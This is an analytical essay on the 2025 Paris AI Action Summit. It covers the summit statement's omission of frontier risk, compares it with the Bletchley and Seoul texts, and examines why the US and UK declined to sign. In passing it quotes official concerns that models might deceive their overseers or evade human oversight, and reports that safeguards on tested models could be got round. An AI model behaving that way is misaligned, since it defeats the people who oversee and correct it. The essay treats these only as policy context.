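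The text does mention safety, although some of the summit's critics said it didn't. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* was more careful, saying that you had to "squint" to find it. The better criticism is that the paragraph assigns no new task on frontier risk, since the signatories undertook only to "keep" and "continue" what they were already doing. They praised the two earlier meetings but merely noted the promises made there, even though the companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit. In diplomatic drafting, to "note" something means to acknowledge that it exists without endorsing it.

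The Seoul ministers had left several matters for the Paris summit to take up, including their planned proposals on risk thresholds. They wanted their safety institutes to share evaluation data and set testing guidelines together. They also reaffirmed developers' "particular responsibility" for the safety of frontier systems. The Paris statement contains nothing on thresholds, safety institutes, testing or developers' responsibilities. It also omits malicious use, which was part of the trust track's brief.

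Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources read the paragraph more favourably, writing in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) that the statement "builds on" the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The statement does refer to them approvingly, which may have mattered to officials who wanted to continue the earlier work. But on frontier risk it adds nothing to the earlier texts and gives much less detail. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's description in RUSI, "the most cursory allusion to the Bletchley aims", is harsh but roughly right.

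The heading phrase may also have a narrower meaning than it seems to. In the technology industry, "trust and safety" is the usual name for the teams that deal with abuse, fraud and harmful content on online platforms. The only risk the signatories went on to name, the risk to information integrity, belongs to that kind of work.

### Eight dangers in three texts

The comparison below covers the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement and the Paris statement. "Named" means that the governments mentioned the problem in recognisable words, and "implied" means that they mentioned a remedy or a field but not the problem.

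| Danger | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Named: "domains such as cybersecurity" | Absent | Absent |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Named for biology only: "biotechnology" | Named: "chemical or biological weapons" | Absent |
| Loss of control | Named: "unintended issues of control" | Named: "evade human oversight" | Absent |
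| Disinformation | Named: "disinformation" | Absent | Named: "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| Market concentration | Absent | Implied: access to resources "in particular for SMEs, startups" | Named: "avoiding market concentration" |
| Jobs | Implied: "employment", among areas where AI poses risks | Implied: "upskilled and reskilled" | Named: "impacts of AI in the job market" |
| Energy use | Absent; "clean energy" appears only as a benefit | Named: "energy and resource consumption" | Named: "energy impact of AI" |
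| Digital divides | Named: "bridging the digital divide" | Named: "bridging AI and digital divides" | Named: "reduce digital divides" |

Some of these marks are debatable. The Seoul ministers wrote about "malicious adversarial attacks", but they meant attacks on a model's safeguards, not the use of a model to attack someone's network. Their "manipulation and deception" likewise refers to a model that deceives the people overseeing it. A more generous reader might count "secure" in the Paris text as a hint at cybersecurity, though the word describes how AI should be, not what anyone might do with it.

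The Paris statement names five of the eight dangers in the table, as many as Bletchley and one more than Seoul. It is the only one of the three to name market concentration, and the only one to treat the effect on jobs as a question that governments need to study. Anyone who cares mainly about those subjects has reason to prefer it. The three dangers it doesn't name are the ones that make up frontier risk.

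In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the mention of information integrity and pointed out that the Seoul declaration had lacked it, but complained that the Paris signatories offered no practical steps. The ministers' text did not mention information integrity either. However, the Bletchley signatories had named disinformation fifteen months before Paris, so the Paris statement brought the subject back rather than introducing it.

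The Bletchley Declaration warns of "catastrophic" harm, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement calls certain risks "severe" and describes how a model might cause them. The Paris statement does not rate the severity of any danger. It presents jobs and energy as topics on which more knowledge is needed, and uses the word "risk" only for the threat to information integrity.

The table leaves out present harms, which get surprisingly little space in the Paris statement given the French argument for attending to the real world. The UK Government's text of the Bletchley Declaration lists fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters that governments need to address. None of these words is in the Paris statement. It mentions gender equality and consumer protection, but only as subjects for reflection in the governance paragraph. Human rights appear there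 too, and in the second paragraph, where the signatories wrote that their approach would enable AI to be "human rights based". This gives some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation that people at the summit said little about present harms either. The signatories dropped frontier risk and mostly added material on access, growth and the environment.

### What a word count shows

Counting a few key words gives a similar result. The counts cover only body text, not titles, section headings, footnotes or separate lists of signatories. They include compounds such as "risk-based" but not related words such as "safe".

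| Word | Bletchley | Seoul ministers | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| "frontier" | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "severe" | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 22 | 1 |
| All words (approximate) | 1,135 | 1,770 | 795 |

The Paris text is the shortest, but its length explains only a small part of the fall in these numbers. Per thousand words, "risk" appears about 16 times in the Bletchley text, 12 times in the Seoul text and once in the Paris text. "Safety" falls from 11 in both earlier texts to 5.

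Such a count is reasonable evidence of what the drafters had in mind, and a zero is better evidence than a small difference. The Paris text also lacks the obvious substitutes for "frontier": "misuse", "control", "testing", "evaluation" and "threshold". If it had used those words instead, the zero would be misleading.

Word counts are poor evidence of how strong a commitment is, because a government could use "frontier risk" repeatedly without promising anything. "Catastrophic" occurs once in the Bletchley text and not at all in the Seoul one, yet the Seoul ministers were far more specific about what could go wrong. The counts also include incidental uses of "safety". One of Seoul's twenty is in the phrase "social safety nets", and one of the four in Paris is in the name of the Bletchley summit.

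The result also depends on the language. In the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), "safety" becomes *sécurité*, which also means security, so nobody could repeat the exercise there. The praise for Bletchley and Seoul is also a little cooler in French, where the signatories underline (*soulignons*) the role of the two summits rather than "commend" it.

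None of the three texts contains the word "existential". In a widely reported complaint, Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said the leaked draft of the Paris statement "fails to even mention these risks". Free Malaysia Today's *World leaders seek elusive common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025) took him to mean the threat to humanity's future as a species. He was right about the draft, but no earlier summit text had mentioned human extinction either. The closest wording was Bletchley's "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is not in the Paris statement.

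### How the wording changed

The first drafts were more ambitious. In December 2024 Frank Hersey, a reporter at MLex, saw a draft closing statement that anticipated international agreement on how to govern AI. It also provided for a new global forum, to which the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the network of AI safety institutes would contribute (Hersey 2024, *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*).

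The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate on 2 December. The Commission showed drafts to their officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, and submitted a final version, revised in response to their comments, on 4 February. The same day, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the drafters had again lowered their ambitions on human rights, jobs, the environment and governance, and had given more prominence to the UN and less to the OECD.

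In an early draft, the signatories committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the companies' voluntary commitments, but the final text only noted those commitments. Hersey, who compared the two versions in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (2025), also found that the final text no longer mentioned the work of the safety institutes' network. Monitoring would have given the signatories a real task, and it would have matched Bouverot's wish to take stock of existing commitments. None of the published papers identifies who removed it.

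The Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), a side document, quotes the summit declaration as promising "to close all digital divides". The declaration promises only "to bridge" them, so the pledge probably quotes an earlier draft.

The draft that Transformer obtained is dated 30 January, twelve days before the summit ended. Its paragraph on safety is identical to the final one, so the drafters had settled its wording before the leak, and neither the outcry that followed nor the arguments in Paris changed it. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the British safety institute, complained that the draft contained nothing concrete about government testing of AI systems. The final statement of 11 February added nothing concrete on the subject.

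The EU gave its approval quickly. Its members' ambassadors chose a written procedure, in which governments reply in writing instead of meeting, and it closed at 19:09 on 6 February with every delegation in favour. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records one reservation, from Italy, about the public interest platform, and none about safety. The EU's members include France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which had all signed at Bletchley and again at the ministers' meeting in Seoul.

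One sentence still changed after that vote. In the copy that the Council circulated on 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". This refers to the governance working group, whose French and Indian co-chairs described their task as a "cartography" of the field. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations over seven months, according to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. In the published statement, the signatories instead only "take notes of" discussions in other forums, the same wording as in the leaked draft of 30 January. Either the French went back to the older sentence or two versions were in circulation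 at once. Either way, the EU's governments had approved a slightly different text from the one published, though the difference does not affect what the statement says about risk.

It is unclear whether the United States had risk removed from the statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh repeats a report in The Times that the United States had stipulated that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text refers to the UN several times and makes the environment one of its six priorities, so the French hosts did not accept all three conditions. Existential risk was already missing on 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office, so American pressure would have had little time to take effect. Hersey does not date the draft that contained the monitoring promise, so the promise could have been dropped before or after the change of government in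 Washington.

### Why reports give 58, 60 or 61 signatories

Part of the confusion comes from the Élysée's first release, on 11 February, which lists 73 numbered signatories. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names only 57, and Cambodia is missing. The other entries include the UN, the OECD, a Paris university, a consumer organisation and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

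The Élysée then issued a corrected list, headed "signatory countries", which added Cambodia and removed the duplicate entry for Estonia and nearly all the organisations. It names 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, so the total is 60, or 58 if only countries are counted. MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025) gave the correct breakdown on the day.

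The figure of 61 is harder to explain. CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs", while AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gave 61 countries and attributed the number to the Élysée. Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two blocs, for a total of 63, and Reporters Without Borders gave 62. Reuters reported that, according to the Élysée, more countries might sign in the hours after the event, so late signatures could explain the higher totals. But neither of the Élysée's lists has 61 countries, and 58 is the only figure that can be checked.

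Whatever the exact total, about twice as many countries signed in Paris as at Bletchley, though the real gain in breadth is smaller than that suggests. Of the 58, 35 had not signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own name, but 21 of those were EU members, which the EU's signature had already represented in 2023. The other 14 include Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay. African signatories rose from three to seven, not counting the African Union Commission.

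China signed, as it had at Bletchley. Six of the original Bletchley countries are missing from the Paris list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several countries besides the United States and the United Kingdom "had refused to sign". The list shows only that the other four did not sign, and a country can be missing from it without having refused.

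### What signing committed governments to

EU papers describe the statement as a "non-binding instrument". Parliaments did not have to ratify it, and courts cannot enforce it. A footnote limits it to civil uses of AI, which excludes military systems.

The Bletchley and Seoul texts were no more binding than the Paris statement, which left the legal position of frontier risk unchanged. The effect of such texts can be political. Officials can see what their ministers have agreed to work on, the next negotiators can start from the existing wording, and outsiders can ask awkward questions later. The Seoul ministers set themselves a date for their work on thresholds, so anyone could ask in February 2025 what had become of it. The Paris signatories set no date or measure of success on safety, which makes it hard to show that they have failed. This lack of firm commitments continued in New Delhi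 a year later, where the signatories of the AI Impact Summit declaration would "take note of" a voluntary charter on access to AI.

Governments still read the statement closely. Italy, for example, voted for it on 6 February but attached a note to the minutes reserving the right to decide later whether to join the public interest platform, because there were "not enough details about it available to date".

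## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

Neither government said publicly at the time which words in the Paris statement it could not accept. British ministers gave general reasons and repeated them for months. The Americans gave none, so the evidence for their motives comes from unnamed sources and a speech on other subjects. Official reasons show what a government wants on the record. Unnamed sources may know more, but nobody can check their accounts, and outsiders' inferences are only as reliable as the facts they are based on.

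### No reason from Washington

Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reported on 11 February that the United States had not immediately explained its refusal. The Law Gazette, a magazine for English lawyers, wrote soon afterwards that the United States had declined to give its reasons.

Journalists looked for the American reasons in the speech that Vice President JD Vance, who led the US delegation, had given at the Grand Palais that morning. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), published by Deutsche Welle, explained the US refusal by listing Vance's complaints. This is a sensible guess, but Vance did not mention the summit statement in his speech, so his reasons for the refusal can only be inferred from it.

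### Vance's speech

The speech lasted about fifteen minutes and was Vance's first abroad as vice president. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the audience at the start that his subject was "AI opportunity". Safety, he said, had been the theme of an earlier conference. He made four main points:

1. American AI will remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wants to be the partner that other countries and businesses choose.
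2. Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI will not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
4. The administration will follow a "pro-worker growth path", in which AI makes workers more productive and does not replace them.

Vance spent the most time on regulation, and his examples were European. He attacked the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, for making American companies police "so-called misinformation". He said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. Both laws are older than ChatGPT, and he did not name the AI Act, the European law that regulates AI models. His complaint was about Europe's general treatment of American technology companies.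 He warned that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on them.

Ursula von der Leyen spoke right after Vance, who had already left the hall. She and Macron defended rules as a way to keep the public's trust but also promised to cut bureaucracy. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," Macron said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Still, CSIS concluded that the Trump administration clearly agreed with Macron's decision to play down rights and risks and stress opportunity and investment.

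Vance also said that the most aggressive demands for regulation very often came from companies that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The worry is reasonable, since a costly rule may protect a large firm from start-ups that cannot afford the same lawyers and testing teams. The heads of three leading AI companies had signed the extinction warning of 2023. But a company's motive for wanting a rule does not determine whether the danger is real, and academics such as Bengio were giving the same warning. Jeni Tennison, who runs the British non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that Vance was championing new competitors and workers' voices, "the very things regulation is needed for".

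His warning about authoritarian partners was plainly about China, which he did not name. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen military intelligence, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He compared this with cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and said that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He also said that people who do not pay for a product are the product. As Hallam points out, DeepSeek's free model had cut the share price of the American chipmaker Nvidia by 17% the month before.

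### What Vance conceded on safety

Critics most readily quoted Vance's line that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He went on to say that countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. In the last minute of his speech, he returned to safety and said his message did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

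That sentence is vague, but the second half of the speech contains something more definite. Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to work with allies to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Misuse is half of frontier risk, though he limited his concern to hostile governments. He also accepted that the internet should be a safe place for children.

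Vance said nothing about loss of control over AI. He closed with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty in the right ones, and compared them with AI. A sabre does nothing unless someone swings it, so the comparison doesn't account for a system that acts against its owner's wishes.

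### The reported American objections

American policy had changed in the three weeks before the summit. Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety and signed a new one, and Vance told the summit that officials were now writing an action plan to avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". Russell Wald, who directs Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, told Reuters that this was an "unequivocal shift" and that safety would no longer be the main concern. A source close to the organisers suggested that they had expected the refusal because the United States resisted strict regulation. Both remarks appear in PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025), a summary of the Reuters report.

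Reports from the negotiations gave more specific reasons. According to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, an official from a signatory country who was at the talks said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS heard the same complaint, along with objections to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Press Association, in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), mentioned reports of American concern about the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". These accounts may all come from the same few conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

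The table sets each objection beside the part of the Paris statement it would apply to.

| Objection | Grade of evidence | Matching passage in the Paris statement | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" and diversity language | Reported from unnamed sources | The title; the priority on open and inclusive AI; "gender equality, linguistic diversity" | Close |
| Sustainability and the environment | Reported from unnamed sources | The title; the priority on sustainable AI; the energy observatory | Close |
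| Multilateral governance, especially through the UN | Reported from unnamed sources | The priority on international cooperation; the UN dialogue and scientific panel | Close |
| Policing of misinformation | Inferred from Vance's speech | The promise to address risks to "information integrity" | Close |
| Partnership with authoritarian governments | Inferred from Vance's speech | None, but China signed | Partial |
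| Too much regulation | Inferred from Vance's speech | None that binds a company or a government | Weak |
| Too much attention to safety | Inferred from Vance's speech | One short paragraph, with no new task on frontier risk | Weak |

The best-supported objections are unrelated to frontier risk. The statement's title contains the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which American officials may have disliked. According to Computer Weekly, Tennison said the refusal was unsurprising because the administration's version of free speech "blacklists these terms".

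The explanation involving misinformation is only an inference, but it deserves more attention than it got. The one risk the Paris signatories named was to information integrity, and Vance regarded government action against misinformation as a cover for censorship. If he read the statement closely, he would have found it hard to endorse the sentence naming that risk.

Vance's main theme, regulation, is a poor match for the statement, which is not binding. University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* notes that the statement leaves room for countries to regulate differently, and that Vance's hopes for workers resemble the statement's own priority on labour markets. The signatories also wanted to avoid market concentration, which is close to his complaint about incumbents. The objection to authoritarian partners would have applied equally to the Bletchley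 Declaration, which the United States endorsed alongside China under President Biden.

Perhaps no redrafting would have helped. A Worldcrunch commentary on the refusal says that the wording did not match the administration's vocabulary, but concludes that the real problem was "the worldview". That is also an inference, though the January orders and the organisers' low expectations give it some support.

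### Britain's official reasons

Early in the afternoon of 11 February, LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) reported that Downing Street would not comment on "live" discussions in Paris. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said only that Britain would sign initiatives that were in its national interest. Starmer did not attend the summit and sent Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, instead.

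Before five o'clock, a Downing Street spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. The spokesperson added that the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". That evening Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said more loosely that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with", according to *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, a report for MLex by Figueiredo and Hersey (2025).

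Members of both houses of Parliament tried for the next five months to learn more. One asked what the government thought of the statement and whether it intended to suggest amendments. *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2025), the government's reply of 26 February, gave the two official reasons and did not mention amendments.

The most informative answer came on 7 March, when Clark (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but could not reach agreement on every part. This means that British officials had asked for changes and did not get all of them.

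On 29 April the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer asked Vallance which words the government had wanted removed. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records that Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details" and then praised the AI Security Institute. On 7 July, during an exchange about AI and the news media, the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked why Britain had refused to sign a statement in favour of safe and trustworthy AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Baroness Twycross, whose brief was gambling and heritage, also promised a letter.

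In that letter, dated 24 July, Twycross (2025) repeated the February explanation almost word for word. She added that the government still intended to bring forward AI legislation, which would have to fit "a broader global approach to AI security". Her letter makes the official position clear, but it is not evidence that this was the real position, since a minister from another department would naturally copy the approved wording.

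### How well the British reasons fit the text

Britain's national security reason for not signing fits well with what the Paris statement left out. The statement omitted frontier risk and therefore government testing, on which Britain had spent far more than the United States or the EU. An official who had worked on the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul ministers' text would have noticed the omissions at once.

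Britain's complaint that the statement was unclear about global governance is less convincing. The signatories did support a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel without explaining what either would do. But Britain had willingly hosted the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, which set up no system of global governance, so lack of clarity alone is unlikely to be why it refused to sign a non-binding text.

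Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. The official answer would be that Britain objected to what the statement left out, which is a consistent but limited explanation.

Two unnamed sources complicate Britain's explanation. According to a PYMNTS summary, a British government source told Reuters of concerns about specific language that Britain could not amend, and said that the Paris approach differed from Bletchley's. The summary's details need some caution, because it also wrongly says that Vance represented the Biden administration, but Clark's answer in March does support the idea that negotiations failed. The other source, a person close to the government, called the wording "too restrictive", according to Unique Tokens.

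The objection that the text was "too restrictive" is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it had too little substance. Both could be true if they referred to different passages, for instance if Britain wanted more on security and less on energy use. Downing Street's use of the word "opportunity" may support this explanation, but no minister confirmed it. The text was also not very restrictive, since it was not binding.

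### What Britain did sign

Britain signed other agreements in Paris. The BBC and Twycross mention ones on sustainability and cybersecurity, and Clark added one on AI's effect on the workforce. The British government was therefore not opposed to green or pro-worker language in itself.

Britain did not share the reported American dislike of multilateral bodies. In early 2025 a minister wrote in the UK government's *FST letter on AI governance* that the government was committed to international cooperation on AI through forums such as the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The minister also noted that Britain had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, alongside the United States and the EU.

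### Did London follow Washington?

Many people suspected that Britain had refused to sign in order to stay on good terms with Trump. Downing Street denied it the same afternoon. A spokesman said "This isn't about the US" and described the decision as a matter of "our own national interest". LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) quotes Alex Norris, the communities minister, telling Sky News the next morning that the government did not make decisions in that way. These denials prove little, because a government that had followed Washington would also have denied it.

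The evidence for the suspicion is circumstantial. Reports that Britain would refuse to sign came out after reports of American objections. Britain had a good deal to lose, as Trump was imposing steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect it, and the BBC understood that London would not retaliate immediately. Of the ten governments that had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul along with the EU, only these two did not sign in Paris. Close American allies such as Japan, Canada and Australia signed, which makes the British decision stand out but also shows that an ally did not have to follow Washington.

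In Britain, the refusal surprised people who remembered Labour's promise to regulate the most powerful models. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reports that many observers saw it as something of a reversal. Tim Flagg, who runs the trade body UKAI, welcomed the refusal partly as a sign that Britain would keep its "opportunities to work closely with our US partners", though he did not claim that this was the government's motive. Tennison said it was "unclear" whether Britain objected to any part of the text or was simply trying to please Trump and American investors.

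Some evidence suggests that Britain was not trying to please Washington when it refused to sign. Britain signed an agreement on sustainability, one of the subjects the Americans reportedly disliked. Later in 2025, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out that Britain had so far resisted American pressure to drop its digital services tax, which falls heavily on American technology companies. A government willing to annoy Washington over a tax might not have needed to please it over a statement with no legal force. But refusing to sign, unlike dropping the tax, cost Britain no money.

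The paragraph on safety had reached its final form by 30 January. Diplomats usually settle such texts in advance and leave only a few disputed passages for the leaders, according to Worldcrunch. British requests for stronger wording on security had therefore probably failed before Vance arrived, and perhaps before the new administration had taken much interest in the text. But governments often sign texts they dislike, and the final decision seems to have come late, since Starmer's spokesperson was still describing the discussions as ongoing on 11 February.

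Nobody outside the British government can say whether Britain would have refused if the United States had signed. Britain's dissatisfaction was probably genuine, and the American refusal probably made it much easier to act on, because Britain would otherwise have been the only founder of the summit series to stay out. Neither CSIS nor the BBC nor the Press Association reports that Washington asked London for anything, so the claim that Britain refused on American instructions has no direct support.

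### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

On 14 February, three days after the summit closed, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the change matched what most people would expect such a body to do. Its scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or attack computer networks, and how it might undermine human control. He said they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination.

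The institute would get a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and it would assess frontier models with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, mostly about using AI in public services and research. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work otherwise "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

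If the work was to stay the same, the new name was mainly a message. The assurance about bias and free speech closely resembles Vance's third point, and Kyle gave it to an international audience three days after Vance's speech. He also said that American companies had "shown the lead in taking security risks seriously". This is probably the best evidence that the British government was considering how Washington would see it.

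Vance would have liked the rest of Kyle's speech much less. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He reported that current safeguards were not sufficient and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round them. AI models had also reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024.

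The government was less consistent about loss of control in its other announcements. The press release lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not systems that escape human control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, and cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". He also told her his department would keep working on bias through other programmes.

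Three days is very little time to set up a new team, a partnership with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic, so the government had probably chosen the new name before the summit ended. The new name and the refusal to sign may both have come from a policy of putting security first and staying out of arguments about bias and inclusion. That policy may have reflected a sincere view of what matters most, a wish to get on with Washington, or both.

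### Criticism in Britain

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, gave the clearest case for signing. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that by refusing, the UK risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. He wanted bolder action against AI-generated misinformation and complained that companies were deciding for themselves how to handle it. The statement's promise on information integrity was therefore valuable to Full Fact.

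His argument is weaker on frontier risk. Britain's credibility on that subject came from Bletchley and its institute, and the Paris statement would have added nothing to either. Signing might still have helped British diplomats, who had more influence over the summit series when they endorsed its texts. The government evidently thought it could accept the loss, and both Vallance and Clark promised that Britain would remain an "active and eager participant" in future summits.

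The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised both the refusal and the text. Birtwistle could not see what the government disagreed with. Gaia Marcus, the institute's director, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits" and offered no tools for holding companies to account. Her complaint resembled Downing Street's, although she wanted much more regulation than the government was offering.

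Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for computing, cared less about the signature. He said that rich countries would have to balance innovation with safety "whether that's through a declaration or not". In a BCS survey the year before, 88% of technology experts had said it was important for Britain to lead on global ethical standards.

UKAI supported the government's decision not to sign, but for a different reason. Flagg questioned how to reconcile environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy. His concern is closer to the reported American objection than to anything a British minister said, and the government had just signed a separate agreement on sustainability.

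### Opposite reasons for the same refusal

The UK government said the text did too little about AI and national security, while the US representative told the summit not to wring its hands about safety. The Law Gazette wrote that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", and CSIS also thought their reasons were very different, though many headlines grouped the two countries together.

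The contradiction is partly about words. In his speech, Vance mostly used "safety" to mean caution and regulation, and he did not object to security in the sense of keeping dangerous technology away from hostile states. Kyle used "security" to mean that too, along with protection against crime. The two governments were therefore closer on misuse than their explanations suggest, and the institute's new name made this easier to see. They differed on loss of control, which Kyle called catastrophic and Vance did not mention.

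The two governments would also have wanted different changes to the text. More detail on global governance would have answered one of Britain's complaints but, if the reports are right, made the statement even less acceptable to the United States. Cutting the references to the UN and the environment might have made it more acceptable to the United States but would not have addressed Britain's objections. A paragraph on misuse like the one in the Bletchley Declaration, wording China had accepted in 2023, would probably have come closest to suiting both, although the title would still have included "inclusive" and "sustainable".

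## How critics and defenders judged the Paris summit

Several people called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", but they had different opportunities in mind. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, meant a chance to confront the security risks of advanced AI. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, writing for the University of Oxford in *Expert Comment*, meant a chance for democracies to agree on how to regulate AI. Nicolás Grossman, who directs an index of responsible AI, complained in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) that governments had failed to tackle the global inequalities that AI contributes to. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, used the phrase for the American and British refusal to sign the summit's declaration, because he thought their signatures would have helped to bury the idea of existential risk.

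These complaints don't add up to a single case against the French hosts, and some of them contradict each other.

### The charge of ignoring an urgent danger

Amodei thanked the French government and then named three subjects that he wanted at the top of the next summit's agenda:

1. Democracies must lead in AI, so that authoritarian states cannot use it to dominate others militarily. He wanted more attention to the supply chain, including chips and the equipment that makes them.
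2. International talks must deal with security risks, from terrorists who use a model to build weapons to powerful systems that act on their own. He asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, with outside evaluators taking part.
3. Governments must track what AI does to work, and eventually make sure that everyone shares in the gains.

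The summit had touched on two of these. Vance talked about keeping AI from authoritarian governments, and the Paris signatories proposed observatories on jobs, close to the monitoring Amodei wanted. The main gap was security risks, where Amodei wanted more than any earlier summit had delivered, since the companies' promises at Seoul were voluntary. He sells the kind of system he was warning about, so he has an interest in making it sound momentous, but the transparency rules he wanted would also bind his own company.

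Academic researchers used stronger words. Bengio wrote that science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them "much more seriously", and that the summit had missed its chance to do so, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the closing statement's silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, which agrees with him. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the leaked draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". His criticism is accurate about frontier risk but overlooks the sentence on information integrity.

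Zvi Mowshowitz went further than other critics in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He wrote that the meeting was "centrally coordination against AI Safety", so in his view governments were working together to suppress the subject, not just neglecting it. He relied partly on a report that Washington had ordered the omissions in the closing statement, but the early date of the safety paragraph makes that report doubtful. The United States also rejected the host's text at the summit, which is hard to reconcile with "coordination". His claim that French, American and EU leaders were all moving towards lighter rules at the same time was better supported. The EU, for instance, had just withdrawn a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

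Mowshowitz also quoted a comparison by the researcher Stephen Casper, who asked people to imagine the 2015 Paris climate conference renamed an "Energy Action Summit", courting the fossil fuel industry, ignoring the scientific reports and producing an agreement that left out climate change. The comparison fits the treatment of the International AI Safety Report, but it is less convincing as a complaint that France broke a duty. The climate conference met under a treaty with a fixed purpose, while nothing obliged France to keep the purpose that Britain had chosen for the AI summits.

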